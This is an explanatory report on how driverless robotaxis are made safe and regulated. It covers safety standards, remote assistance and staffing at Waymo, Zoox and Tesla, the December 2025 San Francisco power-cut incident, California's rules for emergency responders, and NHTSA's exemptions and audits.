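ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. They include situations the system can't handle, such as an object it fails to recognise, and misuse a maker could reasonably foresee. A child leaning on a button is one such hazard, because the button works as designed. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger these hazards, change the design, and then test it against a limit set in advance. The standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended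 use, so it may not cover a teenager who stops the car as a joke.

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) covers the whole safety case for vehicles that run without human supervision. It requires an independent assessment and evidence about matters outside the electronics, including maintenance, passenger behaviour and the work of remote staff. The table shows how the three standards would divide up the ways a passenger's stop button can go wrong.

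| What goes wrong | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| A broken wire means that pressing the button does nothing | ISO 26262 |
| A short circuit stops the car when nobody has pressed the button | ISO 26262 |
| A passenger mistakes the button for the door release | ISO 21448 |
| The ADS stops the car on a level crossing that it has failed to recognise | ISO 21448 |
| A passenger presses the button as a prank | UL 4600 |
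| Remote staff take ten minutes to answer, with the car blocking a lane | UL 4600 |

A maker could satisfy ISO 26262 with a button that almost never fails but still does more harm than good because passengers keep pressing it by mistake. In the overall argument, the maker has to combine the rows and weigh them against the control's benefit.

None of the three standards specifies whether to fit a pedal. UL 4600 sets no maximum acceptable level of overall risk, so the maker has to state what it considers acceptable and defend it. Two possible criteria are that a control should prevent more injuries than it causes and that it should do better than the alternatives.

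UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the safety case remain true once the vehicle is in use. If a maker claims that mistaken presses are rare, it has to say how rare, count them, and revisit the argument if there are too many. Critics of driverless cars have complained that such evidence is lacking. Peter Kurdock, general counsel of the US group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told ABC News that there was "no data behind the promises" in Zoox's plan to operate without standard controls.

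### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that in every million trips, passengers face 2 emergencies in which a control could help, and that each would otherwise injure one person. If a passenger using the control has a 50 percent chance of preventing the injury, the control prevents 1 injury per million trips on average. Suppose also that passengers use it by mistake 20 times per million trips, and that each mistake has a 3 percent chance of injuring someone. The mistakes cause 0.6 injuries on average, so the control prevents more injuries than it causes.

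If there are 50 mistaken uses instead, they cause 1.5 injuries, and passengers and other road users are safer without the control.

| Mistaken uses per million trips | Injuries averted | Injuries caused | Effect of having the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 fewer injuries |
| 33 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Almost none |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 more injuries |

In general, the control is worth having if:

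E × r > M × h

E is the number of emergencies, r is the chance of a rescue, M is the number of mistaken uses, and h is the chance that a mistaken use injures someone. With these figures, the control breaks even at about 17 mistaken uses per real emergency, so it can be worth having even when mistakes greatly outnumber emergencies.

Design changes can affect both sides of the inequality. Suppose a cover over the control cuts mistaken uses from 50 to 25, but also slows people down, reducing the chance of a rescue from 50 to 40 percent. The control then averts 0.8 injuries and causes 0.75, so it is barely better than no control. Gentler braking might do more. If it reduced the chance of injury from 3 to 1 percent and left the chance of a rescue unchanged, 50 mistaken uses would cause only 0.5 injuries.

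A control that does more good than harm may still be a worse choice than another control. A pedal that matches the first row of the table would prevent a net 0.4 injuries. An emergency button might rescue people slightly less often, 45 percent of the time, but have only a 1 percent chance of causing an injury per mistaken use because it brakes more gently. With the same 20 mistakes, the button would avert 0.9 injuries and cause 0.2, preventing a net 0.7 injuries, compared with the pedal's 0.4.

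The example counts every injury equally, which may understate the control's value. If emergencies tend to kill people and mistaken stops tend to bruise them, the control could be worth having even at 50 mistaken uses. The example also counts injuries to anyone, including a motorcyclist who hits the back of the stopped car. A company that counted only injuries to its own passengers would underestimate the harm.

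### What anyone has measured

Nobody appears to have published reliable figures for any of the four quantities among robotaxi passengers. The closest evidence comes from other settings:

- **Emergencies.** The industry documents give examples of emergencies but no rates.
- **Chance of a rescue.** Takeover experiments measured how quickly drivers respond, not how often passengers prevent harm.
- **Mistaken uses.** Toyota's count of emergency stops in the Paralympic village covers trained operators, not passengers.
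- **Chance of injury.** The passenger's fall on the EasyMile shuttle in Columbus is a single case, which gives no rate.

Mistaken uses should be the easiest to count, because a vehicle can record every press and staff can ask the passenger what happened. Estimating the chance that a mistaken use causes an injury would take longer. A company would need roughly 1,000 mistaken uses to estimate a 3 percent chance to within about one percentage point, and at 20 mistaken uses per million trips, that would take 50 million trips. Estimating the rate of emergencies to within 20 percent would also take about 50 million trips. Companies could collect enough data faster by pooling their records, but only if they agreed on what counts as an emergency and what counts as a mistake. ABC News reports that even for crashes, there is no clear standard for which incidents driverless car companies must report.

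A company will tend to see evidence against a control before evidence for it, because mistakes are more common than emergencies. In the invented example with 20 mistaken uses, the control does more good than harm, but a company would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no rescues in its first million trips. It would almost certainly see mistaken presses and passenger complaints, and perhaps an injury, so it might remove a control worth keeping.

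## Who outside the vehicle can stop it, guide it or move it?

When a driverless car gets stuck and nobody aboard has usable controls, help has to come from outside. The company's remote staff can advise the ADS and, in a few fleets, move the car slowly themselves. Police and firefighters may need to stop the car, open it or move it out of the way, and they often depend on the remote staff to do this.

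### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, the ADS keeps driving while a distant person advises it, whereas in remote driving that person does the driving. The difference matters most when the connection drops. A car waiting for advice can still drive itself, but a remotely driven car has no driver until something on board takes over.

Seven US developers described their arrangements in early 2026, after Senator Edward Markey wrote to them. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora designed its driverless lorries so that nobody can drive them remotely. If staff don't answer a lorry's request, the lorry is meant to manoeuvre to safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway.

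Waymo's reply to Markey describes a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to roll forward at 2 mph (3 km/h), at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. This tool is harder to classify than Waymo's others because the agent decides that the car should move and roughly where, which resembles driving, but can't steer it freely. As of February 2026, Waymo had not used the tool outside training.

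### From the vehicle's question to its next movement

Waymo's ADS sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation, and may also send one as an extra check when it could proceed confidently. Software passes the request to an available agent with the right certification. The question may be as simple as whether the cabin is clean, or it may involve finding a path around an obstacle.

While a request is pending, the ADS keeps control of the car and continues to work on the problem. Waymo told Markey that the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. Agents usually answer the rest within seconds. The ADS compares the answer with what the sensors show at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it. The agent returns to a shared pool and may next help a car in another city.

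In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the path. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, then rejoined the road at the agent's suggestion. Because the ADS decided when to move, it didn't matter if the agent's view of the cyclist was slightly out of date.

This check works well for things the ADS can detect itself, but less well for questions about what something means. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. An ADS can check that a suggested path is clear, but if it can't tell whether it has to stop for a bus and asks a remote assistant, it has little to check the answer against.

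Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' claims that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That seems fair. The office also asks whether network delay or the assistant's lack of a US driving licence contributed, but offers no evidence that either did.

### Network delay

A remote driver sees the road as it was when the vehicle sent the picture, and the driver's command takes time to travel back. During these two delays, the vehicle covers a distance equal to its speed multiplied by their sum. It travels further while the driver reacts.

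This delay is why Navya did not drive the Las Vegas shuttle from Lyon, although it had the technical means and staff on duty there around the clock. The NTSB does not give the length of the delay. At another company, Motional, pictures take about 300 milliseconds to reach remote staff, and information takes 80 milliseconds to return. With the same delays, a shuttle at 25 km/h would travel 2.6 m before a command reached it, which is most of the 3 m gap that Navya's shuttle left in front of obstacles.

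The table gives the distance for three round-trip delays. The first two are double Waymo's median one-way delays to its US and overseas staff, and the third is double the worst one-way delay reported by May Mobility, another developer. Neither company drives its vehicles remotely in normal service, so the figures only illustrate what their networks would allow.

| Round-trip delay | At 3 km/h | At 16 km/h | At 25 km/h | At 105 km/h |
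|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 0.3 m | 1.3 m | 2.1 m | 8.8 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.4 m | 2.2 m | 3.5 m | 14.6 m |
| 1 second | 0.8 m | 4.4 m | 6.9 m | 29.2 m |

A delay that is too long for remote driving in traffic may therefore be tolerable for moving a vehicle slowly out of a lane. Even with such a delay, someone in Lyon might have been able to back the Las Vegas shuttle away from the lorry at walking pace, but they would first have had to notice and understand the danger within 11 seconds.

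For remote assistance, delay is less critical because the ADS is still driving. Using Waymo's staff in the Philippines adds only about 0.2 seconds to the round trip, in an exchange that takes several seconds anyway, though Markey's office treats the longer delay as a safety risk. The office's more serious objection is that overseas staff hold local licences and may know US road rules less well. Waymo responds that it trains them in the rules of the places its cars serve.

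### What Waymo, Zoox and Tesla disclose

The companies' replies to Markey and his staff, from February and March 2026, give the most detailed public comparison of who the remote staff are and what they can do.

| | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where remote staff work | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | More than one centre, all in the US | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Number on duty | About 70 | Not given | Not given |
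| Advice to the ADS | Answers questions and suggests paths | Assesses the scene and suggests paths | Gives advice and can change the path |
| Direct movement | The 2 mph tool for clearing a lane | None | Short, slow moves, and remote driving at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |
| Network delay, one way | Typically 150 milliseconds in the US and 250 from abroad | 333 milliseconds at worst | Not given |

Waymo had 70 remote agents on duty, including its Event Response Team, which is based entirely in the United States and handles collisions and talks to police, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). It had more than 3,000 vehicles at the time, or about 43 for each agent on duty. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines.

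Zoox's staff monitor the whole fleet but advise a vehicle only when it sends a request for help. NHTSA's terms would let staff drive a robotaxi remotely to recover or reposition it, but Zoox told Markey that they do not drive remotely. The company also tracks staff workload and may make fewer robotaxis available if it gets too high.

Tesla gives its staff the widest powers. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards, lock or unlock its doors, restart its systems, change its destination and, as a last resort, take direct control. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field crew. This matters more for the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached controls. However, the ADS has to grant access, and the car checks its own condition and the quality of the connection before it accepts a command. Staff may therefore be unable to move a car with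 a serious fault or a poor signal.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles request help. Waymo called the figure commercially sensitive and argued that the number of requests is a weak indicator of performance, since the ADS resolves most of them on its own. That is reasonable as a point about how well the cars drive, but nobody outside the company can tell whether 70 people are enough without knowing how many requests people have to answer.

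Markey (2026) asked NHTSA on 31 March to investigate the companies' remote operations. He has been a persistent critic of the industry, but he accepts in his letter that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

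Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The company explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a car may still send staff a request to confirm its choice. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, which caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The requests backed up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

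According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

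These accounts are compatible, because a fleet can cross thousands of junctions correctly and still block many streets. One car that stops for ten minutes can hold up all the traffic behind it. Waymo's count of successful crossings is evidence that its cars could handle dark signals, but it does not measure the disruption.

A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. Answering car A's request doesn't help if car B is in its way and still waiting for an answer. A system that handles each request separately could miss this.

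Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate completely, because Waymo had too few people to answer requests that its software had generated. The company responded by improving the software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

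Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks. Extra staff can clear a backlog of requests, but they can't help a car without a connection. That car has to be able to finish its trip or park safely by itself.

### How many staff does a fleet need?

The average number of staff busy at any moment is:

(vehicles × time per request) ÷ time between one vehicle's requests

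Suppose a fleet has 1,000 vehicles on the road, each asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds. On average, about 4 people are busy answering requests. If a power cut makes each vehicle ask every five minutes, that number rises to 100, so the company needs 24 times as many people.

Even in normal conditions, a company needs more staff than the average workload requires. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard call-centre formula gives about 6 requests in 10 having to wait with 5 staff, and about 1 in 14 with 8 staff.

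Now suppose the company has 10 people on duty when the power fails. They can answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 vehicles gets an answer once every 50 minutes. A vehicle spends five of those minutes driving and being helped, and the other 45 waiting. If vehicles stand still while they wait, about 900 are stationary at any moment. The example is harsher than San Francisco in one respect, because many of Waymo's cars could resolve the problem without an answer.

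A company could keep 100 people ready, but they would have almost nothing to do on most days. It could also take vehicles off the road, but it would have to remove 900 of the 1,000 for 10 staff to handle the rest, and each removed vehicle would need somewhere to park in a blacked-out city. Zoox's policy of limiting the number of robotaxis when staff are busy would work better if the company acted before the vehicles began to stop.

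Reducing the number of requests is more promising. If better software eliminated 95 percent of them during a power cut, each vehicle would send one every 100 minutes instead of every five, so only 5 people would be busy and a team of 10 could cope. But some of the eliminated requests may have been useful. A company that lets its vehicles proceed without confirmation relies on them to read dark junctions correctly, so it should first check how often answers from staff changed what the vehicles did.

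If each request took 30 seconds and all 70 of Waymo's people were available, they could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one from each of 3,000 cars every 21 minutes. That would be ample on a normal day if the cars seldom need a person's help, but not during a city-wide event in which every car sends a request every few minutes.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argued that the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Requiring each company to show what happens when most of its fleet in one city requests help at once would be more useful than setting a fixed ratio of staff to vehicles. A fixed ratio would be a poor rule because the workload depends heavily on how often vehicles request help.

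### Emergency scenes and police hand signals

Police and firefighters have a different problem when the ADS does not recognise that they are at work. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about what NHTSA called a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. TTD quoted this letter in its objection to the brake proposal. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the letter described vehicles that got in the way of emergency crews and vehicles that failed to respond to flashing lights and fire.

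Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency". The term matches the language of ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It means a developer can't excuse the behaviour by showing that every part worked as designed. KJZZ's *U.S. agency wants developers to prevent automated vehicles from interfering* (2026) reports that NHTSA wanted solutions by the end of July and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against developers that did not address the problem.

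In November, Waymo filed a recall over police hand signals, on the same day as its second recall over closed freeway lanes. Hand signals are the only way an officer can direct a driverless car without a phone, a network or the company's help. They are most common when other systems have failed, as in the San Francisco power cut, when police had to direct traffic at some junctions. A car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop and misses the officer's signal may set off when the officer wants it to wait.

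Besides recognising a gesture, the ADS has to decide whether it is meant for its own lane and whether the person has the authority to give it. An officer may be waving on a car in the next lane, and someone in a yellow jacket may be a construction worker, a volunteer or a prankster.

Obeying a false signal to go is more dangerous than obeying a false signal to stop, because the car may drive into crossing traffic, whereas a false stop usually just delays it. A sensibly designed car would therefore stop for almost anyone who clearly tells it to, but need stronger evidence before moving on a person's signal. It could ask remote staff to confirm, although in a power cut that would add to their queue.

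### Stopping, opening and moving a stranded vehicle

California requires companies to give emergency services an interaction plan for their vehicles. According to the California State Assembly, the plan must now include how to approach the vehicle safely, how to tell whether it is driving itself, and how to disconnect its electrical power. It must also explain how to drive or remove the vehicle, with or without help from remote staff.

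Suppose a robotaxi has stopped across the entrance to a fire station. The crew first needs to be sure it won't move while someone is in front of it, so they call the company and ask staff to hold it still. They may then need to get the doors open, which Tesla's remote staff can unlock in its vehicles. If nobody answers, people inside may be able to get out by mechanical means. The Las Vegas shuttle, for example, had emergency release handles on its doors and a hammer for breaking one window.

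A firefighter can drive a Waymo Jaguar like any other car once Waymo's staff have authorised manual mode. If there is no steering wheel, the crew has to ask someone else to move the vehicle, even if the vehicle has the manual brakes that AAMVA wants to keep.

The table gives the main options in general terms. No single vehicle necessarily offers all of them.

| What still works | Vehicle with a locked steering wheel | Vehicle with no steering wheel |
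|---|---|---|
| The data link and the ADS | Staff unlock manual mode or direct the ADS to move | Staff direct the ADS to move |
| The data link but not the ADS | Staff unlock manual mode and a responder drives | Slow remote driving, if the design allows it, or a field crew |
| The ADS but not the data link | The ADS may pull over by itself, but manual mode may stay locked | The ADS may pull over by itself, or a field crew has to come |
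| Neither | A field crew or a tow truck | A field crew or a tow truck |

The steering wheel makes the biggest difference in the second row, where the ADS has failed but a call still goes through. Any firefighter who can drive can move the Jaguar off the road within minutes, while the other vehicle may have to wait for a specialist to cross the city in the same traffic.

A crew cutting someone out of a damaged electric car will want to turn the power off first. But the Jaguar's gear selector and parking brake need its 12-volt supply, so a crew that only wants to clear the road should move the car before disconnecting anything. Turning the power off would probably also disable the car's voice link and prevent remote staff from seeing the scene.

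### California's 30-second and two-minute limits

California's responder rules implement a state law of 2024 and took effect on 1 July 2026. They apply to companies deploying Level 4 and 5 vehicles that weigh less than 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets these duties:

- The company must answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds whenever its vehicles are on public roads.
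- Each vehicle must have a two-way voice device that connects a responder beside it to remote staff, also within 30 seconds.
- Staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let a responder move it, or make it move as the responder directs.
- When an emergency official sends an electronic message marking out an area, the company must tell its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

The staff who answer must also know what is happening around the vehicle, so a general call centre would not be enough. A 53-minute wait like the one in December would clearly breach these rules. A properly staffed line could have easily handled the 31 calls that dispatchers made that day. At ten minutes each, they would have taken just over five hours of staff time in total. Reserving a few people for emergency calls should therefore prevent the worst waits, even when vehicles are sending other staff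 large numbers of requests.

But the 30-second limit covers only the time to answer. Staff could answer in 20 seconds, spend 15 minutes trying to free the vehicle, and still meet it.

The two-minute rule has a similar gap. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* presents the electronic messages as a way to clear an area, but the company only has to send the instruction within two minutes. A vehicle 500 m from the edge of the area would then need another 90 seconds to leave at 20 km/h, and one stuck in traffic could take much longer. An ambulance averaging 50 km/h travels 1.7 km in two minutes. Officials therefore need to send the message when they dispatch the ambulance, because it is too late once the crew sees a robotaxi in the way.

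The rule does not require vehicles to have an override system that responders can operate themselves. If a vehicle has one, it must let police and firefighters immobilise or move the vehicle, and the company must train them to use it. Otherwise, a company can comply by having staff who will do what the responder asks, which works only with a connection. The DMV requires a redundant communications network, which helps if one provider fails, but a single power cut could take down both networks.

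Companies must also report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle. This should give the public better information than it had in December, but the definition covers only a vehicle stopped in an active lane that someone has to retrieve or drive, in person or remotely. A car that blocks a street for ten minutes, receives advice and then drives away by itself would apparently not count, so many of the 1,593 stops might not have appeared in the reports.

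### Quick access or protection against misuse

A switch on the outside of the vehicle that needed no key, code or call would be easiest for firefighters to use, but also for thieves. Requiring the company to approve every use would make it harder for strangers to take the vehicle, but also harder for a fire crew with no phone signal to move it.

How strictly to control access depends on what the person wants to do. Heavily protecting the stop function would achieve little, because people can already stop a driverless car without permission. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The ability to drive the car away needs stronger checks because it is much more useful to a thief.

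A maker could give responders a local control to move the vehicle without a network connection, but only at 5 km/h and for no more than 50 m. A fire crew could use it to clear a lane, taking 36 seconds to move the vehicle the full 50 m, and these limits would make it almost useless to a thief. The vehicle could still hurt someone, since 50 m is far enough to push a pedestrian against a wall or to end up on a railway track. It should therefore keep stopping for people and obstacles if its sensors still work.

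Emergency services could also carry a key or code. If they all share one, a single loss exposes every vehicle that accepts it. If a state issues 2,000 identical keys and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going missing in a year, the chance that at least one goes missing that year is about 86 percent. Individual codes that expire are safer because the company can cancel one without replacing the rest, but a vehicle with no connection may not receive the cancellation.

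When emergency responders call, remote staff have to decide whether to believe them. The vehicle's cameras can help by showing a fire engine and a uniformed crew, but they help less if the caller is in a control room across the city or if someone near the vehicle is impersonating an officer. California's list of companies' duties to responders sets time limits for answering but doesn't specify how to check who is calling. A company could agree a procedure for this with each emergency service in advance.

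Staff accounts need even stronger protection than keys, because a stolen account might give access to many vehicles rather than one at a time. Waymo and Tesla both require hardware-based authentication, and Waymo limits each agent to the functions they are certified to use. Aurora goes further by leaving remote driving out of its lorries, so an intruder can't take control of one that way. The drawback is that someone has to travel to a lorry if its ADS fails completely.

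Messages that clear an area need similar protection, because a forged one could send a fleet out of a district or keep it away from people who need a ride. Two minutes leaves little time for a person to investigate a suspicious message, so the company's system would have to verify the sender automatically. This is easier if the emergency service has registered beforehand. California gives companies 30 business days to supply the necessary information once an official asks to start sending messages.

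## What do regulators require of vehicles without controls and of the people who supervise them?

US states decide how vehicles operate on their roads, which is why California could set its time limits for answering police and firefighters. The federal government decides whether a car needs a brake pedal or mirrors, so a robotaxi without driving controls has to satisfy both state and federal rules. Unlike US federal law, the laws of Germany, Britain and Japan give a particular person or company a legal duty to supervise the vehicle.

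### Self-certification in the United States

In Europe, an authority approves each type of car before the maker can sell it. In the United States, the maker certifies that its own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA investigates if a certified car appears not to meet them. With few exceptions, a maker may not sell a noncompliant car or put it into interstate commerce, according to NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026), a notice inviting comments on Zoox's request for an exemption.

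Self-certification works well for standards whose tests anyone can repeat, such as the requirement to stop from 100 km/h within 70 m, but less well when the manufacturer and the regulator disagree about whether a standard applies.

None of the federal standards tests how an ADS drives. A robotaxi with a wheel, pedals and mirrors, such as Waymo's Jaguar, can meet them all and needs no federal permission to run without a driver. NHTSA supervises such vehicles once they are on the road, through its powers over safety defects and its crash-reporting order. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS between June and December 2025. The order also covers Level 2 systems. By July 2026, the agency's contact with companies under the order had contributed to seven investigations and prompted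 seven recalls.

### The 2022 occupant-protection rule

The federal crash standards were written for cars with a driver's seat and a steering wheel, so makers were unsure how to apply them to cars with neither. Under a rule NHTSA issued in March 2022, a seat without driving controls counts as a passenger seat, so the person in the front left seat of a robotaxi without controls must have the same protection as a front passenger. The rule also removed many of the crash-protection requirements for vehicles that carry only goods and have no seats.

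The rule dealt only with protecting people in a crash and left the requirements for brake pedals, mirrors and windscreen wipers in place, though some news reports took it to mean that NHTSA had stopped requiring human controls. Even after the rule, Zoox still needed exemptions from parts of two crash standards, Nos. 201 and 208. NHTSA now plans changes to both, concerning sun visors and warning labels, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

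### Temporary exemptions

A company that can't or won't certify full compliance can ask NHTSA for an exemption. For research and demonstrations, the agency can issue one by letter, as it did in 2017 when it let Keolis import the Las Vegas shuttle. Between 2016 and 2025, it issued such exemptions for more than 460 imported automated vehicles in 31 states. US-built vehicles became eligible only in April 2025, and Zoox received an exemption for its demonstration fleet that August.

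Commercial service needs a different exemption, under a regulation known as Part 555. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* sets out four possible grounds:

- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a small manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help the maker develop or test a new safety feature.
- It would help the maker develop or test a low-emission vehicle.
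- The vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies, but the standards would prevent the maker from selling it.

A hardship exemption can last up to three years. Other exemptions can last up to two years and cover no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA must invite public comments and find that the exemption is in the public interest.

The exemption's two-year limit applies to production, so vehicles built under it don't have to leave the road when the two years end. Each vehicle remains subject to the exemption's terms for as long as it exists. A manufacturer that applies for renewal at least 60 days before the exemption expires can keep building vehicles under it until NHTSA decides on the application.

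### Zoox's exemption

Zoox applied for the exemption on 22 August 2025, and NHTSA announced its approval on 30 July 2026. Under the official notice, NHTSA (2026), the exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period, or 5,000 in total. The total is slightly more than the 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's November recall, and far more than the 105 that Zoox had in July.

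According to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, this was the first Part 555 exemption for an automated passenger vehicle without driving controls. The US company Nuro received an earlier exemption in 2020 for a small delivery vehicle that carried no people.

The exemption covers parts of eight standards. NHTSA is rewriting most of them for vehicles without controls, but at different speeds:

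| Standard | Subject | NHTSA's progress by 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No. 103 | Windscreen defrosting and defogging | Change proposed in March 2026 |
| No. 104 | Windscreen wiping and washing | Change proposed in March 2026 |
| No. 108 | Lights and reflectors | Change planned |
| No. 111 | Mirrors and rear visibility | Change planned |
| No. 135 | Brakes, including the pedal | Change proposed in June 2026 |
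| No. 201 | Protection from hitting the interior | Change planned |
| No. 205 | Windows and other glazing | Not among the changes NHTSA listed |
| No. 208 | Protection in a crash | Change planned |

NHTSA granted the exemption on the fourth ground, that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's systems exceed "the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the ADS would "operate appropriately" (Carrier Management, 2026). His remarks suggest that the agency was more certain about equipment such as the brakes than about how the car would drive over years of service.

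Zoox's fleet was too small to settle the second point with crash records. In the United States, about 1.2 people die in road crashes for every 100 million miles driven. If 105 robotaxis each drove 200 miles a day and were as dangerous as the average vehicle, they would be involved in about one death every 11 years. NHTSA could therefore conclude very little from one year without a death. Even 5,000 robotaxis would be involved in only about four deaths a year at that rate, so NHTSA also needs to look at more frequent events.

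### Operating terms that NHTSA can change

NHTSA put the detailed conditions in a separate document, called an operational authorization. Baker Donelson and Carrier Management describe the main ones:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and all remote operators must be in the United States.
- The robotaxis may not run in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an older companion.
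- Zoox must publish maps of where they operate and may not sell them to the public.
- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- It must report incidents within set periods, with crash data, video and police reports, and send monthly figures on events such as disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations.
- NHTSA can modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion, and can order every vehicle to cease operating if it identifies an imminent safety risk.

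The weather and location terms apply in addition to the limits in Zoox's own ODD. Zoox can ask NHTSA to relax these terms as its technology improves, and the agency can do so in a public letter without reopening the whole exemption. NHTSA adopted this method because fixed terms would soon be out of date for a system that changes with each software release.

The same flexibility lets NHTSA tighten the terms quickly. To terminate the exemption itself, it would have to find either that the exemption no longer served the public interest or that it was based on false or misleading information, and publish a notice. The drawback of this flexibility is that the public has less say in changes to an authorization than in the original grant. NHTSA discusses the terms with the company and then publishes them.

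Regulators also need to plan an order to cease carefully, because hundreds of robotaxis stopping wherever they were could block a city's streets, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco power cut. A sensible order would normally let them drop off their passengers and park, unless driving further would be dangerous.

### Federal conditions that depend on the cabin

These terms apply to Zoox because its vehicle lacks equipment that the standards require. Waymo's Jaguar has that equipment, so Waymo has no equivalent federal terms. Waymo can use remote agents in the Philippines, which Zoox's terms would forbid, and decide for itself when the weather is too bad to drive, subject to its state permits.

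The difference in requirements has little to do with safety. A passenger in the back of a Jaguar can't use the wheel or pedals either, and both companies depend on remote staff when the ADS needs help. If one robotaxi needs US-based assistants and weather limits, there is a strong case for requiring them for the other.

NHTSA is rewriting the standards and says that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it finishes. A new robotaxi without controls could then comply fully with no exemption, so no federal terms on remote staff or weather would apply to it. Vehicles that Zoox had already built under its exemption would remain subject to its terms.

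Standards for automated driving itself could fill the gap. NHTSA began work on them in March 2026, and Morrison expects the first by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. The agency is funding a three-year project to gather data for them. If the brake and mirror rules change years before the driving standards arrive, federal oversight of these vehicles could weaken in the meantime. That risk partly supports the transport unions' demand that driving standards come first.

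### Is Tesla's Cybercab legal?

Reports from 2026 disagree partly because Tesla's position became clear only in September. At the end of July, Carrier Management reported that the company had not explained how it would get regulatory approval. On 3 September, Tesla began commercial service in Austin and told NHTSA that it had certified the Cybercab as meeting all applicable standards. By Tesla's account, then, the Cybercab needs no exemption and is not subject to the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year that comes with one. *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (Axios, 2026) notes that the company's plans depend on making Cybercabs by the millions.

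NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Among other things, it wants to know how far Tesla's certification depends on treating some standards as inapplicable to a car with no driver. The agency then ordered Tesla to answer under oath, with a possible penalty of $139 million (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). The answers were due on 30 October (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers*). Tesla answered the 21 questions, but the public version of its response contains no information (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*).

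NHTSA had apparently not announced a decision by early December, so the Cybercab is on the road under Tesla's own certification, without an exemption or NHTSA's agreement that it complies. Opening an audit does not make the car illegal, but if the car doesn't comply, it has been in violation of federal law since its first day in service, because certification does not excuse non-compliance.

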